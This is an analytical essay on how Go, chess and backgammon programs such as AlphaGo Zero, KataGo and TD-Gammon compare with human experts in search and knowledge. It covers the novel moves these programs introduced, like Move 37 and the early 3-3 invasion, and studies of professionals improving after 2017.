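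Players thinking aloud can leave out whatever they consider too quickly to put into words. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* by inferring how far people look ahead from the moves they chose. Their participants played a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers' computer model of a player scores a position by counting simple patterns, extends the most promising line of play, drops the poor ones, and sometimes fails to count a pattern. They fitted the model to each participant, and it predicted about 41 per cent of the moves held back for testing.

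The versions that fitted best looked four to six moves ahead. Players in a separate group gained about 90 Elo points over five practice sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

They are cautious about the estimated depth, which is greater than earlier studies found or the participants' accounts suggested. The model plans the later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching when its decision is no longer likely to change, and a version that stops earlier gives a lower estimate. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* calculates from their data that the model extended its tree an average of 636 times per move. This number is a setting in a model of a simple game, so we should not treat it as a count of a Go professional's thoughts.

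KataGo examines about 26,000 positions in 20 seconds. That is about 260 times as many as a Go professional who considers 100 positions for a difficult move, or 26 times as many as one who considers 1,000. Nobody has measured well how many positions Go professionals consider, but KataGo probably examines tens to hundreds of times as many. Stockfish's advantage over a chess grandmaster is much larger.

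### How much of the game self-play covers

AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games contained about 7 × 10^8 moves, at 150 moves a game. With 1,600 visits for each move, the program made about 1.2 × 10^12 evaluations. One copy playing at 0.4 seconds a move would have needed about nine years to play these games. Silver and colleagues finished in three days, so they must have run more than a thousand games at once on average.

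By comparison, Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games, which would have required about 3.75 million decisions from him. If he considered 100 positions for each decision, he examined about 4 × 10^8 positions in his career, or one for every 3,000 that AlphaGo Zero evaluated. If he considered 1,000, he examined one for about every 300. These estimates leave out his study of other people's games.

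But neither player had covered more than a tiny fraction of the game's legal positions. Even if AlphaGo Zero had never evaluated the same position twice, it would have covered only about 10^-158 of the 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version for 40 days on 29 million games. At the same number of visits per move, its fraction would be six times as large.

Most legal positions would never arise in a sensible game, so this comparison exaggerates how much the program missed. But even if only two moves were worth considering at each turn, a game of 150 moves could unfold in about 10^45 ways, or 10^33 for every evaluation.

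AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of the game must therefore come almost entirely from generalisation. The network evaluates a new position by the features it shares with positions from training. Human experts also generalise, but from fewer examples. The program's extra experience matters because it lets the network learn finer distinctions and correct more of its mistakes, not because the program has checked the alternatives that humans left unchecked.

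### What remains without search

Silver and colleagues also tested the network of the 40-day version without search, having it play the move with the highest prior. They rated it in a tournament with the other versions of AlphaGo, which had five seconds per move. On their Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 (3,144) and far weaker than the one that beat the elite player Lee Sedol (3,739). The network alone was still very strong, but only search made AlphaGo Zero clearly superhuman.

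However, we can't conclude that 2,130 points of its strength came from calculation and the rest from judgement. The search uses the network at each new position, so a better network also improves the search. Silver and colleagues showed this by training networks of different designs on the same self-play games and giving each the same five seconds of search. The program's rating was about 1,200 points higher with AlphaGo Zero's network design than with the design used against Lee Sedol. Part of the gain came from faster computation, but they thought better learning mattered more.

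The network's instinct comes from search. Training moves its priors towards the results of 1,600-visit searches, so the network learns to predict immediately which moves a search would select. The next search starts from these better predictions, and the network then trains on the results. A human expert who recognises a good move at a glance may similarly be drawing on calculations from years of study.

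In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far such learning can replace search in chess. They took 10 million games between people and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable settings to reproduce the estimates, then had it choose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

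In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level. It can't have done this from memory, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resigned lost games where programs kept playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

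They also compared AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, with and without search. These tournament ratings are on a different scale from the ratings against people:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

DeepMind's network scored 2,299 in the same tournament, while Stockfish scored 2,711 with the time limit it had used to produce the training examples. A search of only 400 visits raised both other programs' ratings by more than 400 points. We can't compare these gains directly with the 2,130 points in Go, because AlphaGo Zero had time for many more visits, and frequent draws shrink the differences between chess ratings.

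Programs described as playing "without search" may still do some searching. A program using only its value network tries each legal move and compares the resulting positions, which amounts to looking one move ahead. DeepMind's network likewise evaluated about 30 legal moves in a typical position. When its top five moves all appeared to be winning, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, because the network sometimes switched between different ways to win. A network may even look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues note that its successive layers could carry out repeated steps like those of a search. They also compared smaller networks that had the same total size but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 55 per cent of a set of puzzles and the one with 16 solved 81 per cent, but 32 layers brought no further improvement.

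*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network designed for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it outperformed their own network at a similar size and with less computation. In one test position, it found the only drawing move and recognised a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the Leela network BT4 as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone. The paper reports that BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, but this is a weak test because a strong master might well do the same.

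The chess results weaken the idea that a player must calculate explicitly to use a machine's discoveries. Without searching, a network can play at the level of a strong human expert, using judgements that originally came from search. This suggests an easier version of the Go experiment with evenly matched professionals, in which two copies of a network without search play many games from a customary move and from its modern replacement. If the new move still did better, its advantage would not depend on superhuman reading. The result would not settle whether the same is true for people, because a network and a professional of equal strength make different mistakes.

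### Where the design searches widely and where it does not

The programs examine more positions for each move than any individual player does, and they learn from more games. Their design gives much less reason to think that they try a wider range of strategies than a whole profession does. The search concentrates on moves the network already rates highly, and training reinforces those ratings. All the games also come from a single line of players. In each round, AlphaGo Zero's best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. AlphaGo Zero had no equivalent of the Chinese professionals of the 1960s, who were a separate community from the Japanese, with its own habits.

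Some evidence shows variety within that line. During self-play, AlphaZero discovered and frequently played all 12 of the most common human chess openings. AlphaGo Zero's favourite corner sequences changed during its three days of training. After ten hours it preferred a weak move, and after 47 hours it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, then moved on to a new variation. These changes resemble the fashions in human openings, but took only days. They show that the program tried different strategies over time, but not that it explored more of them than people had.

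But a player can also find good moves that others missed by learning without their habits, even if it searches no more widely than they do. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so it never learned which moves professionals considered improper. Its preferences in corner positions came entirely from the results of its own games. Its discoveries could therefore reflect independence from human habit as much as the amount of search.

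The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned its priors from human games, so it gave low priors to moves that people rarely played and searched them less. It chose such a move only if the move did well enough in the search to collect more visits than the moves a human expert would have expected.

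## The moves the programs played that professionals had not

The priors AlphaGo learned from human games roughly show how unusual each of its moves was for a human player, but not why. People may never have thought of the move, may have tried it and lost, or may have known it and underrated it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of the match, on 10 March 2016, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Professionals regularly used shoulder hits against stones on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth, and pressing it down there let him take a wider strip of territory along the side, which players considered too much to give away.

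In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) connects Move 37 to two earlier moves. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut through Lee's stones, which professionals usually do much later, and never without first extending along the bottom of the board. It added another stone at move 29, and Move 37 made the plan work. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

After the match, Google estimated the chance that a human would play Move 37 at one in 10,000. The estimate came from a network trained on human games, not from a count of how often professionals had declined the move in similar positions. The games came from an online server, and Silver and colleagues describe them as amateur games.

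One in 10,000 is also less rare than it sounds. A game lasts about 150 moves, so if every position offered one move with this probability, players would make such a move about once in 67 games. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture cites the same figure, but it does not support his claim that "no experienced human player would ever have played it". According to Google, the network gave the same odds to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he found during play and which led to his only win.

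*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that AlphaGo must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low prior. Later analysis suggests that the choice was not peculiar to AlphaGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange.

Old game records can't show whether professionals had tried and rejected Move 37, because it belonged to one position. Professionals knew the shape but thought it unsuitable so far from the edge, so "known but undervalued" describes it best. They could also make sense of it quickly, since Kierulf explained its purpose in ordinary Go terms on the day of the game. But explaining a move after seeing what followed is much easier than choosing it. Only games between professionals from that position could show whether a human playing Black would have gained from the move.

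### The early 3-3 invasion

A player who opens a corner on the 4-4 point leaves room for the opponent to invade underneath, at the 3-3 point. The invader gets a small living group in the corner, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which helps in later fights and in building territory.

Professionals objected to making this trade early, when the board was mostly empty and the wall could be most useful. Lin writes that before AlphaGo, they considered the invasion only when the ordinary approaches to the corner were bad, for example because the defender already had stones along both sides. A new wall close to those stones would be partly wasted.

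The textbook sequence ended with two exchanges that players made automatically. The invader played a stone on the second line, at the foot of the wall, and the defender blocked it. Then the invader connected that stone, and the defender protected the wall's weak point. According to resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), the invader kept the initiative but gained too little to justify making the wall so much stronger.

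*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's account of the program's new openings, explains that AlphaGo left these exchanges out. The corner is then less settled, but the invader can live there even if the defender attacks first, provided the invader answers correctly. The defender's wall still has weaknesses, and the invader can use the free turn to play where the wall would have been most useful.

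The Master version of AlphaGo invaded early in only two of its 60 online games in January 2017. In 50 later games against itself, AlphaGo did so about 40 times, according to the professional Michael Redmond in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017). He said even the first two invasions were shocking because professionals took it as common knowledge that invading early was bad.

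The old judgement may have been correct about the sequence that professionals had in mind. Suppose that the invasion is worth g points without the final exchanges, that the exchanges cost c points, and that the customary approach to the corner is worth b. If

g − c < b < g

then players were right to reject the invasion they knew, although a better one was available. To find it, they had to question the ending of a sequence that they had already decided not to start.

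The ending may also have been right in many positions where people did invade. In the online discussion *Early-early 3-3*, Fairbairn (2024) describes a 1980 title game in which Yamabe Toshiro invaded at the 3-3 point on move 12 and made the traditional exchanges. KataGo's analysis appears to support both decisions. Yamabe, who lost the game, said he had invaded mainly because he didn't know what to do in another corner, and wondered afterwards whether it was too early. Others in the discussion pointed out that his opponent already had stones on both sides, so the invasion fitted the conventional advice. AlphaGo's innovation was to invade before those stones were there. If the exchanges usually worked in the positions where players made them, experience would have reinforced the habit.

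Professionals mostly rejected the early invasion on principle. In a 1964 textbook, the champion Takagawa considered a position in which the defender had extended widely along one side. He called the 3-3 invasion wrong because the defender's reply would give that extension its full value. According to Fairbairn, modern programs' evaluations contradict this judgment. Lin writes that AlphaGo was the first to invade beneath a lone 4-4 stone, "apart from beginners". Nobody can be sure of that, because so many old games are missing from the databases. Beginners did try the move, though, and their teachers discouraged it. An article from the American Go Association recalls that a strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who invaded so early, and a teacher would have screamed.

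Calculation is a weak explanation here. Professionals routinely solve local problems such as whether a small group in the corner can live. Some continuations have become extremely complicated, and players in *Has AI taught us anything new recently?*, an online discussion, mention one of more than 40 moves. But resigning in sente describes three simpler continuations that are enough for strong amateurs, and says that either player can avoid the most complicated line, which offers only a tiny advantage.

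Professionals also explained and developed the idea. Li Zhe argued that the invasion's real purpose was to take away the space the 4-4 stone needed to make a secure group, so that the wall could become a target. Lin called the automatic exchange a "blind spot" in Go theory, and the evidence supports him. Experts were capable of seeing that they could skip the exchange, but habit kept them from considering it.

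### The Magic Sword and the second-line crawl

In the Magic Sword, a family of complicated joseki, one player usually takes the corner and the other takes the side. AlphaGo often preferred to give up access to the outside in return for territory. Baker and Fan write that most players would not consider this, because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. AlphaGo then approached the wall, which can come under attack if the opponent doesn't reinforce it.

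The Korean professional Kim Jiseok soon used the new variation in a tournament and won. One win is very weak evidence that the variation is better, but it shows that a professional could play it successfully. Experts had studied the Magic Sword closely because of its complications, so some of them may have considered the variation in private and rejected it because they misjudged the wall.

AlphaGo's crawl along the second line went against the proverb that a player gets influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones there and gained just four points of territory, while its opponent gained strength facing the centre. In return, AlphaGo kept two opposing groups apart, then gradually reduced their influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage.

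Professionals knew about crawling along the second line. The proverb against it is sensible advice for most positions, but AlphaGo found an exception. This case best fits the calculation reading, because the six stones lose points immediately and the compensation depends on the moves that follow. A human who reduced the opponent's influence less accurately might have been left with four points and a bad position. But players who dismissed the crawl because of the proverb would never have calculated whether it worked.

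| Move | Human view before AlphaGo | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Good shape, but too far from the edge | Known but undervalued |
| Early 3-3 invasion with the old ending | Gives the opponent too much outside strength | Rejected, mostly on principle |
| Early 3-3 invasion without it | Players completed the sequence automatically | Apparently never considered in serious play |
| New Magic Sword variation | Leaves the opponent a powerful wall | Not considered by most players |
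| Second-line crawl | Condemned by a proverb | Known but undervalued |

None of these is clearly a move that professionals played in many serious games and gave up after losing with it. If human limits in calculation explained most of the new moves, we would expect more such cases. But the famous examples are a biased sample, because people remember the moves that shocked them and pay less attention to old moves that a program revives.

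Programs have also revived some older human ideas and confirmed some modern ones, but have rejected just as many, according to *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*, another online discussion. Sometimes professionals were already changing in the same direction as the programs. *AI joseki preferences* (2017) describes a joseki chosen by Master that had been gaining popularity among professionals since 2000.

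### Ideas that later programs dropped

A program's preference is not always an improvement. *Has AI taught us anything new recently?* reports that Master's favourite continuation after the 3-3 invasion fell out of favour when programs trained entirely by self-play preferred others. In a personal blog post, *3-3 invasion*, Idiomdrottning argues that many other early lessons from AlphaGo did not hold up because its search overvalued safety and territory. The post doesn't identify the moves, so it is weak evidence for how many there were. Idiomdrottning does agree that the 3-3 invasion lasted.

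Versions of AlphaGo also differed in the moves they played. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* (2017) examines positions in which a player has ignored an approach to a 4-4 stone and the opponent approaches it from the other side. Master usually connected solidly, while AlphaGo Zero tended to place a stone in contact with one of the attacking stones. Humans often wedged a stone between the opponent's stones, as they had done since at least 1881, but that move never appears in the published AlphaGo games.

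361points suggests that this could be the second-biggest human blind spot, after the 3-3 invasion, if AlphaGo considers the wedge bad rather than slightly inferior. The games don't show which is true, because in competitive play AlphaGo Zero chose the move its search had visited most. Even a move that was worse by only a hundredth of a point might therefore never appear.

Agreement among separately trained programs is better evidence. In *What about this Alphago Joseki?*, Gomoto says one corner sequence from AlphaGo's games also appears in more than 20 professional games. Another player in that discussion says two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF, found it independently, although Leela Zero's later training included some of ELF's games. A related sequence includes an empty triangle, a clumsy arrangement of three stones that players learn to avoid. People had considered the sequence too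 ugly to examine, but the programs rated it as generally acceptable.

Rules about good shape save human players a lot of calculation, much as a program's priors do. But a rule that is right nearly every time can still keep players from finding the exceptions.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero had no such rules to begin with, so its training record shows how much of human Go knowledge a player can reach independently. Silver and colleagues published examples from different stages:

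| Training time | Play |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Tries greedily to capture stones, like a human beginner |
| 10 hours | Favours a weak corner move |
| 19 hours | Shows the basics of keeping groups alive, influence and territory |
| 47 hours | Plays the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 hours | Plays balanced games with several connected battles |

The weak move at ten hours was apparently the 1-1 point, the corner intersection, which is nearly worthless in an opening. The human joseki that AlphaGo Zero discovered included the small avalanche and the "attach and draw back" sequence. The version of the 3-3 invasion that it favoured at 47 hours was also common among professionals, so it had reached a human solution through self-play before it found one it rated higher.

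AlphaGo Zero was late to learn ladders, in which the chased stones zigzag across the board. A single stone in their path, even on the far side, can decide whether they escape. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says that novices see the repeating pattern and extend it in their minds, while AlphaGo Zero, "not capable of extrapolation", had to experiment. The network did generalise to new positions, so the quoted phrase is too strong. But it had no simple way to represent the rule that the same few moves repeat until the stones meet something, and its search had to follow a long sequence to find the result.

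To compare AlphaGo Zero with the network trained on human games, Silver and colleagues measured how often each network's first choice matched the move that a professional had played:

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero learned without seeing any human games, and within its first 24 hours of training it defeated the player trained on them. Yet it also came to agree with professionals on about half of their moves. Many of those moves were probably obvious, such as capturing or saving stones, but the larger and stronger version of AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one did.

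The networks' predictions of who would win professional games tell us something about the calculation reading too. The paper reports the average squared error on a scale where always predicting a 50 per cent chance would score 0.25. The human-trained network scored 0.207, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero did better, with 0.177. (A sentence in the paper's main text says that the human-trained network was better at this, but the reported errors show the opposite.)

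In the notation used earlier, AlphaGo Zero had learned v^m, the value of positions when programs play on, but its estimates also predicted what happened when humans played on. So those estimates could not have depended entirely on superhuman play afterwards. The comparison is limited because Silver and colleagues trained the other network on amateur games and gave winning and losing only a hundredth of the usual weight. It also averages over ordinary positions, so it can't show that any particular new move works for people.

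### Chess, backgammon and a very small board

Self-play does not seem to regularly expose large gaps in expert knowledge. In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most common human openings. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) found that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, a reply to one of the oldest openings. Vladimir Kramnik had used the Berlin to take the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000. He recalls in the paper that to choose it, he had to trust instinct and the human assessment of the position.

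Humans and AlphaZero reached similar openings from opposite directions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded human games. People began with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and gradually accepted more first moves. AlphaZero began by giving all moves equal weight and narrowed its choices. Its early play was varied because it had not yet learned which moves were good, not because it was designed to explore, but this still meant that it began without favoring any one tradition.

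Backgammon has an early example of a program correcting experts. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, which learned mainly by playing against itself. For some opening rolls, such as a four and a one, experts usually left a single piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to protect it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated the two pieces furthest back. Experts compared the two moves by having computers play out the positions many times, and most adopted the program's choice. They could use it without calculating any better than before, which fits the view that they had overlooked it because of a blind spot.

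Go on a 7 by 7 board is small enough for people and computers to analyse in great detail. Analysts had agreed for decades that under Japanese rules Black should win by nine points with perfect play. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts the correct result at eight. Under Chinese rules the result is probably still nine.

White saves the point by first making a cut that looks like a wasted stone. If Black captures the cutting stone, a later White move threatens to squeeze Black's stones, so Black has to answer that move. Without the cut, Black could capture the later stone. If Black resists, a series of very complicated fights follows. Most earlier analysts had rejected the opening move that depends on this trick.

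This error probably arose in part from human limits in calculation, but also because nobody had put together the relevant knowledge, which had been public for years. In 2011 Chou and colleagues published an analysis that included the right moves. They missed the significance of their result because they did not track who would play last, which analysts usually use to convert a Chinese score to a Japanese one. Later analysts, including Li Zhe in 2015, may not have known about the paper. Another good move appeared in Japanese work before 1990 but was missing from some later solutions.

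KataGo also found several good moves that break the usual rules of shape, including empty triangles. Its first judgements were sometimes wrong, and deeper analysis corrected them. The eight-point result has not been rigorously proved, so further analysis may still find something unexpected, even on a board this small.

### Why experts came closer in some games

Timing explains part of the difference between chess and Go. Chess programs had beaten the world champion 20 years before AlphaZero, and professionals had spent those years checking their openings by computer. The common openings that AlphaZero rediscovered had therefore survived both human competition and machine analysis. Go professionals had no comparable program before 2016. A fairer comparison would use the chess openings of about 1990.

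The chess and Go comparisons also use different standards. A named chess opening often specifies only the first few moves, whereas a program has to reproduce a longer sequence to match a Go joseki. Chess is also more forgiving because strong players draw so many games. Several openings may lead to a draw with perfect play, in which case none of them is a mistake.

Chess players had better opportunities than Go players to learn from results. There are 400 ways to play the first two moves in chess, one by each side, and more than 16,000 in Go after removing symmetrical duplicates, so popular chess positions recur far more often. Mistakes in chess openings are also easier to identify, because a bad opening may lose a piece or expose the king within a few moves. A slightly inferior corner sequence in Go may lose only a point, and nobody may notice it 200 moves later.

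In backgammon, positions recur constantly, but luck with the dice makes small errors hard to detect. If one way of playing an opening roll of four and one won one percentage point more often than another, it would take about 10,000 games with that roll to tell the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence. Since only one game in 15 begins with that roll, players would need to record about 150,000 games. TD-Gammon could play that many, and computers could later start every test game from the position being studied.

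On the 7 by 7 board there was no luck and the starting position was always the same, but few people studied it and no professional's income depended on playing it correctly. On the full board, professionals all automatically made the same exchange in the 3-3 invasion, so the habit put none of them at a disadvantage. So few people invaded early that results could hardly have shown the exchange to be a mistake.

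## What professionals learned from the programs

From 2017, professionals could have a program check any move, including those they had always played automatically. What they learned is evidence about why they had missed the programs' moves. A blind spot should disappear once somebody points it out, because the player is already able to see that the move is good, but a program's advantage in calculation should persist, since watching it read thirty moves ahead doesn't enable a person to do the same.

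This test is imperfect because people can memorise the result of a calculation they could never have performed, as Shin Jin-seo may have done with the long joseki he followed in 2026. Professionals' better play in the opening, where the same corner sequences recur, could therefore come from memory or understanding. Better play later in the game, when nearly every position is new, would be much stronger evidence of understanding.

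### Seventy years of moves, judged by KataGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The games come from the database that Beheim used. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that people learned from the programs mainly in that part.

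For each move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after either choice. They scored the human move as

quality = 100 − (W_program − W_human)

where W_program is the chance of winning, in per cent, after KataGo's move, and W_human is the chance after the human's. If KataGo gives the player 52 per cent after its own move and 49 per cent after the human's, the human move scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 lines of play for each decision, or 58 billion in all.

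The average quality of professionals' moves stayed almost flat from 1950 to 2016, which the researchers had not expected, and then rose sharply. The first ten moves may have been an exception to the flat trend, as they seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined again. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings but abandoned them because they did not fully appreciate their value.

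A second index measures how early a game departs from every earlier game in the database. It equals 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence of moves new, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. The index tended to fall over the decades because each game was compared with more earlier ones, but it jumped after the programs arrived.

The jump doesn't necessarily mean openings became more varied. If every professional had switched to the same new opening in 2017, the index would still have risen, because few earlier games had used it. We would need something like Beheim's effective number of openings to measure how much players differed from one another in a given year.

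Shin and colleagues then asked whether new moves had improved more than others. Their regression was

quality = β₁ × after + β₂ × novel + β₃ × after × novel + controls

Here "after" is 1 for moves made after the programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and "novel" is 1 for the first new move in a game and 0 for all other moves. The controls allow for differences between players and between move numbers. The estimates were 0.598 for β₁, −0.608 for β₂ and 0.515 for β₃, which give these averages relative to an ordinary move before the programs:

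| Type of move | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Before the programs appeared, new moves were usually worse than established ones, at least by KataGo's evaluation. Professionals therefore had good reason to follow precedent, even though some of the precedents were wrong. After the programs appeared, new moves were almost as good as ordinary ones.

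The study's title claims more for novelty than these figures support. Each game has only one "first new move", so novel moves make up about one in 60 of the total. Their improvement of 1.11 points contributes less than 0.02 to the overall rise of about 0.61, and ordinary moves account for the other 97 per cent of the rise. Novelty's share is this small partly because the regression counts every move after the first new one as ordinary, even though those moves also belong to a game that nobody had played before. Novelty may matter more than the arithmetic suggests, but this regression can't show it.

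### Whether the programs caused the rise

A before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes. The regression compares each player's moves with the same player's moves at other times, so a new generation of stronger players does not explain the trend. Cheating is also an unlikely explanation. Karlsson, a writer who discussed the findings, points out that the games in the database took place in person, with precautions against cheating.

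Timing provides a better test. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. It used Leela Zero, an open-source program, to measure how far each move fell short of the program's choice, in percentage points of winning chance. The average gap was 3.5 points. It barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but fell clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public. Players could then see a program's candidate moves, its rating of each one and its replies to moves they proposed themselves.

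Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning, not just its moves. That is plausible, but professionals also had only a handful of AlphaGo games to copy in the nine months after the match with Lee. AlphaGo's 60 online games began at the end of December 2016, and DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo's 50 games against itself until May 2017.

South Korea's compulsory military service gave the researchers a comparison group. Players in the army could enter a tournament at most once a month and had little access to the programs. After Leela Zero's release, the gap shrank by 0.278 points more for other professionals than for those in the army (standard error 0.094). Between AlphaGo's victory and that release, the difference was only 0.076 (standard error 0.133). These results are good evidence that access to the programs mattered, but weaker evidence that the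 open-source programs taught players more than AlphaGo had, because the two estimates are little more than one standard error apart.

Soldiers also miss ordinary practice, which could explain the difference even if the programs had no effect. The researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect of service on their moves. But this check used only 1,343 monthly averages, against 4,887 in the main comparison.

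*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared players by age and country, using the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. The moves were again rated with Leela Zero. In February 2017, a program called Leela became the first publicly available one that could match the best humans. Before then, the professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than Leela Zero's. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent, and it kept shrinking from one quarter to the next, as we would expect if people were learning.

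Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than the Japanese, who had searched for AlphaGo on Google far less often. The three countries' averages had been similar before 2017. Japanese professionals used the programs too, so the comparison probably understates the effect. No single comparison is conclusive, but it is hard to think of another cause that would have favoured the young over the old, Korea over Japan and civilians over soldiers, all from about 2017. The final version, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), analyses 749,190 moves and also finds that players' choices moved closer to the program's suggestions.

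### Memorised moves and understood moves

Players whose moves became more like the programs' may have been copying them. Shin and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose for the replies that players made just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence should have run out. It rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, where hardly anyone could have memorised the whole position because 99 per cent of games were already unique by move 21.

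The researchers also checked whether players' new moves were copied from programs. After 2016, new moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers then generated 600,000 moves of program-against-program play and added them to the record as if they predated AlphaGo, so that copying one of them would not count as novel. The jump in novelty remained. However, 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, and a professional could easily have studied a program's sequence that was not among them.

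Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist who was not on the research team, told Scientific American that "clearly, AI can help improve human decision-making". The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues from the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the programs have had very little effect on human performance.

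The blogger's main objection is that the tests suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, while Go players memorise sequences for one corner or side, and these sequences hardly affect one another while the centre is empty. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the position after move 7 did not appear in a database of 80,000 games. Yet up to move 36, both players made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

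Simple arithmetic supports the objection. A player who knows 20 joseki for each of the four corners can combine them in 160,000 ways, even before counting different move orders. That is more than the number of games in the study. Nearly every game could therefore be new as a whole even if all its parts were familiar, so we can infer little about understanding from the improvement in moves 21 to 50.

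The blogger also objects to the test that removed KataGo's first choices. Early in the game there are often more than ten moves that programs rate almost equally, and strong players know many of them. Someone who plays KataGo's fourth choice may have memorised it, and the opponent may have memorised the reply. The tests by Shin and colleagues therefore can't distinguish memorisation from understanding as well as they hoped, though this doesn't prove that professionals only memorised.

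tuesdaybornwhale then makes a stronger claim, which depends on what happened later in the game. In the 2020 study, the gap between the professionals and Leela Zero shrank for moves 1 to 50 but not for moves 51 to 140, the part of the game where it was widest. The blogger considers the first 60 moves seldom decisive, and reports making only five to ten real decisions in them in a typical tournament game. On this view, professionals copy the programs' patterns without understanding them well enough to play better once the pattern ends.

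The data in the 2020 study by Shin and colleagues end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release, and the 2023 study leaves out everything after move 60. Neither study can show whether professionals have since improved in the middle game. The blogger knows players who have clearly improved by studying with the programs, so a small average effect may hide large differences between people.

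Professionals could also have improved somewhat in the middle game without reducing the measured gap, because the analysis measures mistakes by lost winning chances. As the blogger points out, a one-point mistake greatly reduces a player's winning chances in a close game but barely changes them in a game that one side has practically won. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more of their games will still be close at move 50, and the same mistakes after that will reduce their winning chances more. Repeating the analysis with points lost on the board would show whether their middle game had improved.

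Still, the contrast between the opening and the middle game is the most useful result here for separating the two readings. A player can reuse a good opening move even without understanding it. Middle-game positions seldom recur, so the player needs either a general principle or a fresh calculation. If mistaken principles had caused most of the professionals' middle-game errors, we would expect more than two years of access to the programs to have corrected some of them. The lack of progress suggests that calculation mattered more there. Shin and colleagues allow that middle-game positions may instead have too little in common for players to extract new principles from them.

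Professionals could have had a blind spot in the opening even if they improved by memorising the programs' moves. A professional can learn in a minute to leave out the last exchanges of the 3-3 invasion and then play on with ordinary skill, so this improvement was always within human reach. A player who memorises a sequence of 50 moves, in which every deviation needs an exact answer, is relying on the program's calculation. The studies count both as better moves and don't report how much of the improvement came from each.

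### What the improvement is worth

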